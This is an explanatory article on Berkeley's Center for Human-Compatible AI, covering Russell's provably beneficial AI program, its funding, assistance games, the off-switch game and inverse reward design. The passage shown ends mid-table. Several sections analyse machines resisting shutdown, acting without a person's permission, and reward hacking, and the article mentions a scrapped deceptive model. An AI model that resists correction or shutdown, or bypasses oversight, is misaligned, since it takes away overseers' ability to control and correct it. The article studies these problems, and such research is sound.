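# The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Stuart Russell's program for provably beneficial AI

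## What is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and what did it set out to do?

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to keep AI systems safe and under human control. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science there, founded it in August 2016 and directs it. It aims to turn AI research as a whole toward what Russell calls provably beneficial AI, meaning machines that can be proven, under stated assumptions, to make people better off. The center's main proposal is that designers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that start out uncertain about what people want, learn it from them, and defer to them while learning.

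Russell studied physics at Oxford, earned his doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Most computer scientists know him as the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. More than 1,375 universities in 119 countries use the textbook, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Stuart Russell*. The foundation gave him a fellowship in 2019 for a project titled "Provably Beneficial AI". He disagrees with how the field defines its task, a definition that earlier editions of his own textbook taught.

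### The standard model and its flaw

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". Designers fix an objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. The objective is often a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number based on how good it is. In chess, the rule gives 1 for a win, one half for a draw, and 0 for a loss. Nothing else about the game matters to the result, but few goals outside games can be stated so briefly and completely.

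Russell's main example in *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) is social media feeds. Ranking systems choose what about half the world's population reads and watches each day, and they optimize fixed objectives such as "engagement", which in practice means things like clicks and time spent. Engagement doesn't measure most of what readers care about, including whether a post is true and whether an hour of scrolling leaves them angry at their neighbors.

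The omission does little harm when the optimizer is weak. If the system only sorts twenty recent posts from friends, the one that gets the most clicks is usually one the reader is glad to see. But a system with the same objective that picks from many millions of posts and tracks each reader's responses for months will find the rare posts that hold attention at the expense of everything else. It may also find sequences of posts that change the reader into someone who clicks more predictably. The reward function penalizes neither. The same gap in the objective does more damage as the machine improves, because a better optimizer finds more ways to gain what the objective counts by giving up something it omits, and carries each one further.

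Russell adds that these systems have pushed people toward extremes and eroded civility. He offers no measurements for this in the progress report, and researchers still dispute how much ranking algorithms contribute to polarization. The argument about optimizers depends only on two weaker claims, that what keeps readers engaged isn't always good for them and that a stronger system is better at finding the cases where it isn't.

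Russell was still making the same case ten years after the center opened. In October 2026 OpenAI had just scrapped a model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell discussed the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to an account of the interview in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that the standard model had worked well in the laboratory. A robot that can only drive around a building can safely follow an order to fetch a visitor, because people can foresee nearly everything it might do. A system with wide powers in the outside world has no such limits. Russell compares its designers to King Midas, who stated his wish perfectly clearly and then watched his food and his family turn to gold.

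Russell concludes that if people cannot write down a complete and correct objective for a powerful machine, the standard model must eventually fail. Designers could instead patch the objective as they notice mistakes. Social media companies have tried this, and Russell calls the results mixed. Patching also relies on people noticing mistakes and surviving them, and neither is safe to assume with a very capable system.

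### Three principles in place of a fixed goal

*Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book for general readers, puts three principles in place of the fixed objective. In the center's own later wording, they come to this:

1. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior provides evidence about them.

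Russell's approach depends mainly on the machine's uncertainty about its objective. At the center's launch he imagined a household robot that is told to clean the bath and grabs a white dress to use as a rag, because nobody had told it that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. A robot that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from the owner's shout of protest, while an uncertain one can treat the shout as evidence that the next wipe would do harm. Russell argues from this that uncertain machines act cautiously and allow people to switch them off. CHAI researchers have worked out these claims in small mathematical games between a person and a machine.

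Russell describes the new model as strictly more general than the standard one. In the new model, a machine is uncertain in the sense that it spreads probability over many possible reward functions. The standard model is the special case in which a single function has all the probability. A machine that becomes certain of the wrong reward function too early therefore loses the protection that uncertainty gave it.

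The basic technique for inferring what someone wants from their behavior is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a high total reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behavior of someone who is already pursuing it. In 2016, Russell gave the example of a person who drags herself out of bed and does all the grinding and steaming needed to make a caffè latte. A robot that watches her learns something about the value of coffee at that hour.

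Suppose, with invented numbers, that making the coffee takes her 3 units of effort, and she makes it every morning. If she chooses sensibly, we can infer that the coffee is worth at least 3 to her. One day the beans run out, and she does not walk to the shop, which would take 10 units, so the coffee is worth at most 10. Each further choice can narrow the range, but many reward functions will still fit, since she may enjoy the ritual and not the drink.

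The upper limit of 10 also depends on the assumption that she chooses sensibly. If she stayed home only because she wrongly believed the shop was closed, that limit is wrong. Russell conceded at the launch that people differ widely in their values and are far from perfect at acting on them. Any method of this kind therefore needs a model of how a person's choices relate to her wants, and the quality of its answer depends on that model.

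### What "provably beneficial" promises

The word "provably" refers to a conditional theorem. If the person's choices reflect her preferences in a specified way, the machine updates its beliefs and picks its actions by a specified procedure, and the world behaves as the model describes, then on average she does at least as well with the machine as without it. If any assumption fails, the conclusion may not hold. Russell acknowledges this limit in the 2022 progress report, writing that machines built on the three principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

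He was bolder at the launch, saying that keeping AI under human control requires "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions". A formal proof can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real people. Admirers of the center have sometimes missed this distinction. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation for donors, credits CHAI with proving that its method leads to provably beneficial systems that necessarily defer to humans, which is a stronger claim than the center makes.

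In the October 2026 interview, as InternetUA reports it, Russell said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want. He considers that goal unattainable. His view is largely consistent with the program, which does not promise such knowledge and has always assumed that the machine lacks it.

The center also uses "provably" in an engineering sense. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023*, Russell (2023) writes that it is not enough for a system to seem to work; one must be able to prove that it will work across a wide range of expected and unexpected situations. His example is Go. Deep learning programs had long played at a superhuman level, but CHAI researchers found a weakness that the programs' long winning record had hidden. They could beat the programs with a simple strategy that would fool no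 human player.

The center is far from being able to prove anything about large language models. Russell points out that nobody designs such a model in the traditional sense. Developers train a network, which then performs its task by principles they do not know. The theorems about beneficial machines concern idealized agents whose beliefs and choices a theorist can write down, so they guarantee nothing about chatbots now in use.

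In October 2022 the center held a workshop on closing that gap. The US National Science Foundation funded it, the first time government money had paid for a CHAI workshop, and 51 people came to Berkeley for a weekend on "Provably Safe and Beneficial AI". They included specialists in formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that software meets its specification), control theory and safety engineering, along with people from law, medicine and defense. The Berkeley meeting covered how to build AI systems that verifiably do what they ought to do, while a companion workshop, held online, covered how to decide what that is. The Berkeley meeting was intended to produce a research agenda, which suggests that the engineering was still at an early stage six years after the center's founding.

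### Founding and first research topics

Berkeley announced the center on August 29, 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Russell's fellow investigators at Berkeley were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who work on robots, and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. The others were Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Russell said he expected to add people from economics, philosophy and other social sciences.

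Open Philanthropy, the center's main founding funder, initially recorded four research areas that the center might take up. The first, and the only conventional machine learning project among them, was learning values by inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video. Russell was hopeful about text in particular, since almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. The second was how to score outcomes in terms that are only partly defined and partly observable, like "health" or "death". The third was the structure of human value systems, allowing for people's inconsistency and limited powers of calculation. The fourth was a set of conceptual questions about what an ideal value system would look like, how to trade one person's wishes off against another's, and whether values stay stable over time.

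According to Russell, by April 2022 the center had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5. It is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and has branches at Cornell and Michigan.

### Who has paid for it

Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants on behalf of large donors, has been the center's main funder throughout. It is now called Coefficient Giving, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). It supported the center directly through three grants: $5,555,550 over five years in 2016, $200,000 over two years in 2019 for graduate students and postdocs, and $11,955,246 over five years in 2021. The funder updated the 2021 figure in April 2024.

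Together these total $17.7 million. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, puts the same funder's total at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The update therefore probably added about $600,000. The entry also lists nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

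More money from Open Philanthropy reached the center indirectly, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supplies services to university research groups. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI can hire a web developer or an engineer directly. The grant it describes, $403,890 in July 2017, also covered some of BERI's own staff. Another $250,000 in 2019 was for machine learning engineers to work with the center. In February 2022 BERI received $1,126,160, mainly to build and run a computing cluster for CHAI, and a later grant of $500,000 over two years supported interns. Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote *Human Compatible*.

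Open Philanthropy funded the center in 2016 as much to build the field of AI safety as to produce particular research results. It expected a well-funded center at a major university to make AI safety easier for researchers to learn about and work on, and to establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. Its early look at the history of philanthropy suggested that successful efforts to build new fields very often included new academic centers. Russell himself was another reason for the grant, because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

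According to the 2016 grant page, Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell had other grants, including $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but he had already committed most of the money from these grants or soon would.

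Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good, with both conditions required. The funder's pages on its later grants to the center don't include the outcome, and no published assessment is known. To spend $2 million a year, the center would have needed nearly as much from other sources as the grant supplied. As evidence on reputation, Founders Pledge cites advice that Daniel Dewey gave to donors in 2017 and reports some evidence that the center was helping the technical field to grow. But Dewey investigated several of the center's grants for Open Philanthropy, so this is the funder's own opinion at second hand.

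It is unclear who funds the center in 2026. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the last large award to January 2021, so its five-year term ended around January 2026. No public record of a direct successor has turned up. The closest is a $775,000 gift in February 2025, listed in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, but it went to Anca Dragan's own laboratory. CHAI names Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, as its sponsors, but the list is undated and still uses the main funder's old name. The ten-year Leverhulme funding must also be at or near its end.

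The center also takes donations from the public, online or by check to the UC Berkeley Foundation, according to CHAI's *Donate* page. It was still active in the summer of 2026, when it invited about 250 people to a four-day meeting on the California coast (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). Its funding may come from unannounced gifts or what remains of the 2021 grant.

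## How can a machine help someone whose goals it does not know?

Russell's three principles describe a machine that serves a person's preferences without knowing them, but they don't specify how it should choose its actions. The center's researchers study that choice with a formal model called the assistance game. A person and a robot (here, any AI system) act in the same world and share one payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name CIRL.

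Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with having the robot infer the person's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning and then act on it. A robot that copied her reward function would want coffee for itself every morning, when it should want her to have some. The method also assumes that she behaves as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes her coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a robot very little about where the spare beans are. She might do better to slow down and explain, and the robot might do better to ask questions.

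### The parts of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states, each describing the world at one moment;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward parameter, written θ, which encodes what the person wants and which only she observes;
- a reward function, which gives both players the same number at each step, depending on the state, the two actions and θ;
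- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) that together produce the highest expected total of discounted reward. Both players receive more reward when the robot knows more about θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

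Games in which two players hold different private information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only private information. A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person one instruction for each possible value of θ. She follows the instruction for her own θ, and her action gives the coordinator evidence about that value. The coordinator therefore faces a problem with one decision-maker and a partly hidden state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its hidden state combines the world state with θ, so a game with 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ becomes a problem with 1,000 hidden states.

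In a problem of this kind, the robot needs only the current state of the world and its belief about the hidden part, θ, to choose an action. This belief is a set of probabilities over θ, which the robot updates by Bayes' rule after each thing the person does. It can discard the rest of the history, because two histories that end in the same state and the same belief call for the same action. The person can also work out the robot's belief and choose her actions partly for their effect on it.

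The reduction finds the best that two players could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand. Real people have no such agreement with their machines, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how they would reach one. The POMDP can also take a lot of computation to solve.

### Why an expert's demonstration can mislead

The worked example is about office supplies. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The value of a paperclip is θ and the value of a staple is 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

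Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this expert behavior concludes that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her turn is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

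The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while the mixed plan is always worth 51. The mixed plan is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). A pure expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

This proves that expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. But averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds only about 0.3 to a total of about 69, because most people in this example have a clear favorite.

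Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a simulated navigation task, where a demonstrator steers around a grid and the robot then takes over from a random position. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment did not test how well people teach. But the result suggests that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behavior to teach the robot.

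### The off-switch game

The center's best-known argument about control comes from a much smaller game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a single proposed action, whose value to a person is U. She knows U and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, bypassing her off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

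A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can only pick the option that looks better on average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either alternative:

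E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose it believes U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Acting at once is worth 10, the average. Deferring is worth 18, because she blocks the action whenever U is below zero. The difference of 8 gives the robot an incentive to leave the switch alone, even if it has no built-in tendency to obey.

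The result depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about U. If the robot assumes the switch goes off at random, as in a power cut, it learns nothing by waiting and so has no reason to prefer waiting.

### When the person makes mistakes

The person may make the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, the good cases contribute 18 to the average, and the bad cases would contribute −8 if she let them all through. Deferring is then worth 18(1 − p) − 8p, or 18 − 26p. This is less than the 10 the robot gets by acting alone when p is above 8/26, or about 0.31.

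So the robot will accept a fairly careless supervisor only because it is so unsure of the action's value. In the table, the action's average value stays at 10 while the robot's belief narrows around it.

| Robot's belief about U | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
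| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

In the middle row, asking gains only 1.25 even if the person never makes a mistake, so a robot that loses more than 1.25 by waiting for her answer would also act without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people rarely get important decisions wrong and the robot's belief about an action's value is bell-shaped, with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to defer is then σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), where π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of approving the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgment, and shrinks with the risk of a needless correction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality.

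Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to install a big red off switch. In simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure. Artificial doubt reduced a robot's usefulness more as the number of available actions grew.

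In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the question to a robot that receives a long series of orders and may refuse any of them. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by pooling the evidence from all her past orders, because her mistakes partly cancel out. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows her only when her order is the right one. In theory, its disobedience benefits her on average, provided that its model of her is correct.

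### When the machine's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's model of the person's goals has the wrong features. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. For instance, a cleaning robot whose model didn't include noise would treat an order to stop vacuuming at midnight as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still eventually did better than one that followed every order. They concluded that designers should err toward including too many features.

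They also proposed a safety check. The robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how many it would have followed if it had reasoned from each order alone. If its model is sound, it should have followed nearly all of them. Otherwise, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this check offset some of the harm from missing features.

Carey (2017) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the check can fail. Suppose a bug makes the robot record a good action, such as shutting down, and a bad action as the same thing. Whenever the person orders the good action, the robot predicts her order perfectly and passes the check, but then carries out the bad action instead.

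In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error in the programming turns the −50 into +54. That robot calculates that the risky action is better in either case, so nothing the person tells it, including an order to shut down, can change its choice. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever she does.

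If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, she can ask for the safe action and then switch off any robot that ignores her, which raises her average result to 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the shutdown button works.

Carey acknowledges that none of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. He objects that people want an off switch for when something in the design has gone wrong, and a guarantee that holds only when the design is right is no use then. He argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, so his objection is mainly to relying on assistance games alone.

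A prior can cause problems even if it includes the person's true goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who start with a stack of two blocks and each add one to build either a square or an L. The square needs both new blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the square and puts a block at the side.

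A robot that treats this as ordinary expert behavior learns only a little from it, because someone building the L might also have started at the side. If the robot initially gave the square a probability of 20%, that rises to 33%. It still considers the L more likely, so it puts its own block on top and finishes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not have helped her, since the robot would then have added the side block and completed the L. Whenever the robot starts out assigning the L a probability above two-thirds, she has no move that gets her the square.

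As in the paperclip example, the remedy is for the robot to expect the person to teach it. A person who wanted the L and knew how the robot reasons would have started with the top block, because that move leaves no doubt about her goal. If she starts with a side block instead, the robot can infer that she wants the square. It becomes certain after that one move, even if it had strongly favored the L before.

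Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this works for games they call action-separable, in which the person can signal each goal distinctly without losing any reward. The office-supplies game is not action-separable, because a person with θ at 0.49 must give up 0.02 in reward to make her goal clear. The proof also assumes that the person reasons almost perfectly about the robot. "Corrigible" here means only that she can steer the robot to any goal on its list, not to a goal missing from it.

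### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because the person knows something that it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this reason will eventually no longer apply, a problem he calls fully updated deference. A capable machine could refuse to be switched off, go on studying people until it had learned all it could about their preferences, and then act on its conclusions without them.

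Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the gap that this argument relies on. In their game the switch is the only source of information about U, and they noted that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the earlier example, a robot that could find out U for itself would get 18, the same as if it deferred to a perfect judge and more than the 15.4 it gets by deferring to someone who errs one time in ten.

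Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that drew replies from both Russell and Yudkowsky, gives a deliberately absurd example. A machine has learned that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, and it is unsure only about the color. Its alarmed makers try to shut it down. It asks them what their favorite color is, they answer red, and it no longer needs them. The machine was uncertain and learned from people, but it was uncertain about the color when it needed to be uncertain about whether to make paperclips at all.

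Russell replied that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper, because it starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually. He also rejected the complaint that learning preferences just replaces the problem of writing down the right goal with the problem of writing down the right learning rule. He considered that progress, since nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but one can write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but argued that if the rule settles on the wrong answer, having learned that answer does nothing to make the machine accept shutdown.

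Much of this disagreement depends on the machine's prior over the person's preferences. If the prior gave some probability to her real preferences, and the machine has a correct model of how she behaves, then by the time it stops deferring it should refuse only the shutdowns that would hurt her, as with the toddler in the car. But if the prior excluded her real preferences, no amount of evidence can make the machine consider them. As in Carey's problem, it will then resist correction when she most needs to correct it, though here only after it stops deferring.

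### When the machine knows something the person does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. They work at CHAI, and Russell is one of them. In their main example an assistant has obtained some code to delete files on a person's computer. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but not which operating system she has. She knows her system but can't see the code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

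| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she has to decide without knowing which code it holds. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The overall expected payoff is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

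Here the person is perfectly rational and the machine shares her goals exactly, yet the best machine sometimes bypasses her for her own benefit. An outside observer would have trouble telling this assistant from one of Carey's faulty robots, since both act without permission for reasons the person can't see.

Garber and colleagues proved that the original result still holds when the person knows everything the machine knows, so always deferring is among the machine's best policies. In the opposite case, where the machine knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the best assistant always asks when she sees only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other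 without permission. This raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 but reduces her control.

If the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring to them is optimal again. This is not guaranteed when communication is limited. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the machine one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Communication would be limited for any machine that takes in far more than a person could read.

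## Do the methods work beyond small examples?

Under the standard model, the reward function a designer writes is the machine's goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the machine should treat the reward function as evidence about the goal. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those, but it may be a poor guide in others.

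### Reading a reward function as evidence

In the model, the designer has a true reward function w* but writes down a substitute, or proxy, w̃. She is more likely to write a given proxy the better it works in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w*))

Here V is the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by optimizing the proxy w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. If β is 0, she picks one at random. The robot can use Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible true reward function from the proxy and the training environment.

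The main example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer never thinks of lava, and her training map has none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot considers three reward functions that differ only in whether a lava cell is worth −10, 0 or 10. On a map without lava, each route scores the same under all three, so she would have been equally likely to write her proxy whichever one was true. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the proxy, and the three remain as probable as before.

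This uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. If the three values are equally likely, lava is still worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes average reward will cross it to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each route by the worst of the reward functions it still found plausible, so it counts lava as −10 and goes around. But it also avoids good things the designer forgot to mention, and the researchers expected that robots would eventually need to ask her follow-up questions.

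They tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava, and compared it with a robot that took the proxy literally. There were four conditions:

- **Side effects.** The robot had an indicator for every terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
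- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each cell, and the proxy was a linear formula fitted to those numbers.
- **Classifier.** The proxy depended on a program that labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, with no label for lava.

The robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the first two conditions and did substantially better overall than the literal robot. The classifier condition was much harder for both robots because the program was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

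The method takes a lot of computation. To turn the formula into probabilities, the robot needs a normalizing term that covers every proxy the designer might have written, and evaluating each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the term in two ways. The first samples a limited number of proxies. The second computes how a robot optimizing the actual proxy would behave in training, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behavior.

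The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the robot's features comes close to the true reward function. If the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, it might have no way to weight them that penalizes lava and still treats the other terrains correctly. Missing features caused similar problems for the obedient robots that Milli and colleagues studied.

No person wrote a reward function for these tests, but in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had users write a separate one for each environment. Their method then inferred a single reward function that fit them all. Users found this faster and easier than writing one function for all the environments at once.

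### Why assistance games are hard to compute

The computation needed to solve an assistance game through the hypothetical coordinator grows quickly with the number of possible values of θ, because the person needs an instruction for each one. If she has 3 possible actions and θ has 2 possible values, there are 3² = 9 sets of instructions. Combined with 3 robot actions, that makes 27 options. With 20 values of θ there are more than 10 billion, and exact planning methods scale badly with the number of options.

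Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid most of this work. Planning methods of this kind start at the last step and work backward, using a formula called the Bellman update to compute the value of each choice from the values of later ones. At each stage, the planner already has the robot's future responses. Since the person knows θ, the planner can compute her best action directly and ignore all her other possible instructions. It then only has to search over the robot's actions, and the example has 3 of those. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal.

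The researchers tested the new update on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six in about 0.3 seconds. With three ingredients, the old method failed to finish in two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

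The new update also works for people who make mistakes, provided their chance of choosing each action depends on how good the action is. In simulations with four recipes, the person and robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person chose her actions partly to teach the robot. When she ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not. A small pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people teach this way, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

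### A building assistant in Minecraft

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with small numbers of possible goals, usually ten or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistance game with about 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer the design from what she does. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. Both players earn 1 point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 for each mistake.

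Laidlaw and colleagues first tried training the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a simulated builder. Most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to place almost none and barely helped. One way to make it more active was to reward it only for its own blocks, but they warned that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building.

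AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero uses tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and explores the promising ones further. The search needs the result and reward of each move, but here both depend on a blueprint that the assistant isn't shown. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each cell of the finished house and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate the rest of the game.

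Working with the same simulated builder on houses that were not in the training data, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7% and reduced the builder's actions to 191. AssistanceZero did just as well without searching, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

The simulated builder matters as much as the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and tried eight models of their behavior. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best ones combined imitation with planning. After ten minutes, the model the researchers chose had finished 75% of a house on average, compared with 80% for real people.

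They then compared three ways of training an assistant. The first resembles code-completion tools, in that the assistant predicts the builder's next action and takes it when confident. The second starts from the same predictor and trains it to imitate an expert human assistant, like the first stage of training a chatbot. The third is AssistanceZero. In the table, all three work with the better simulated builder.

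| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
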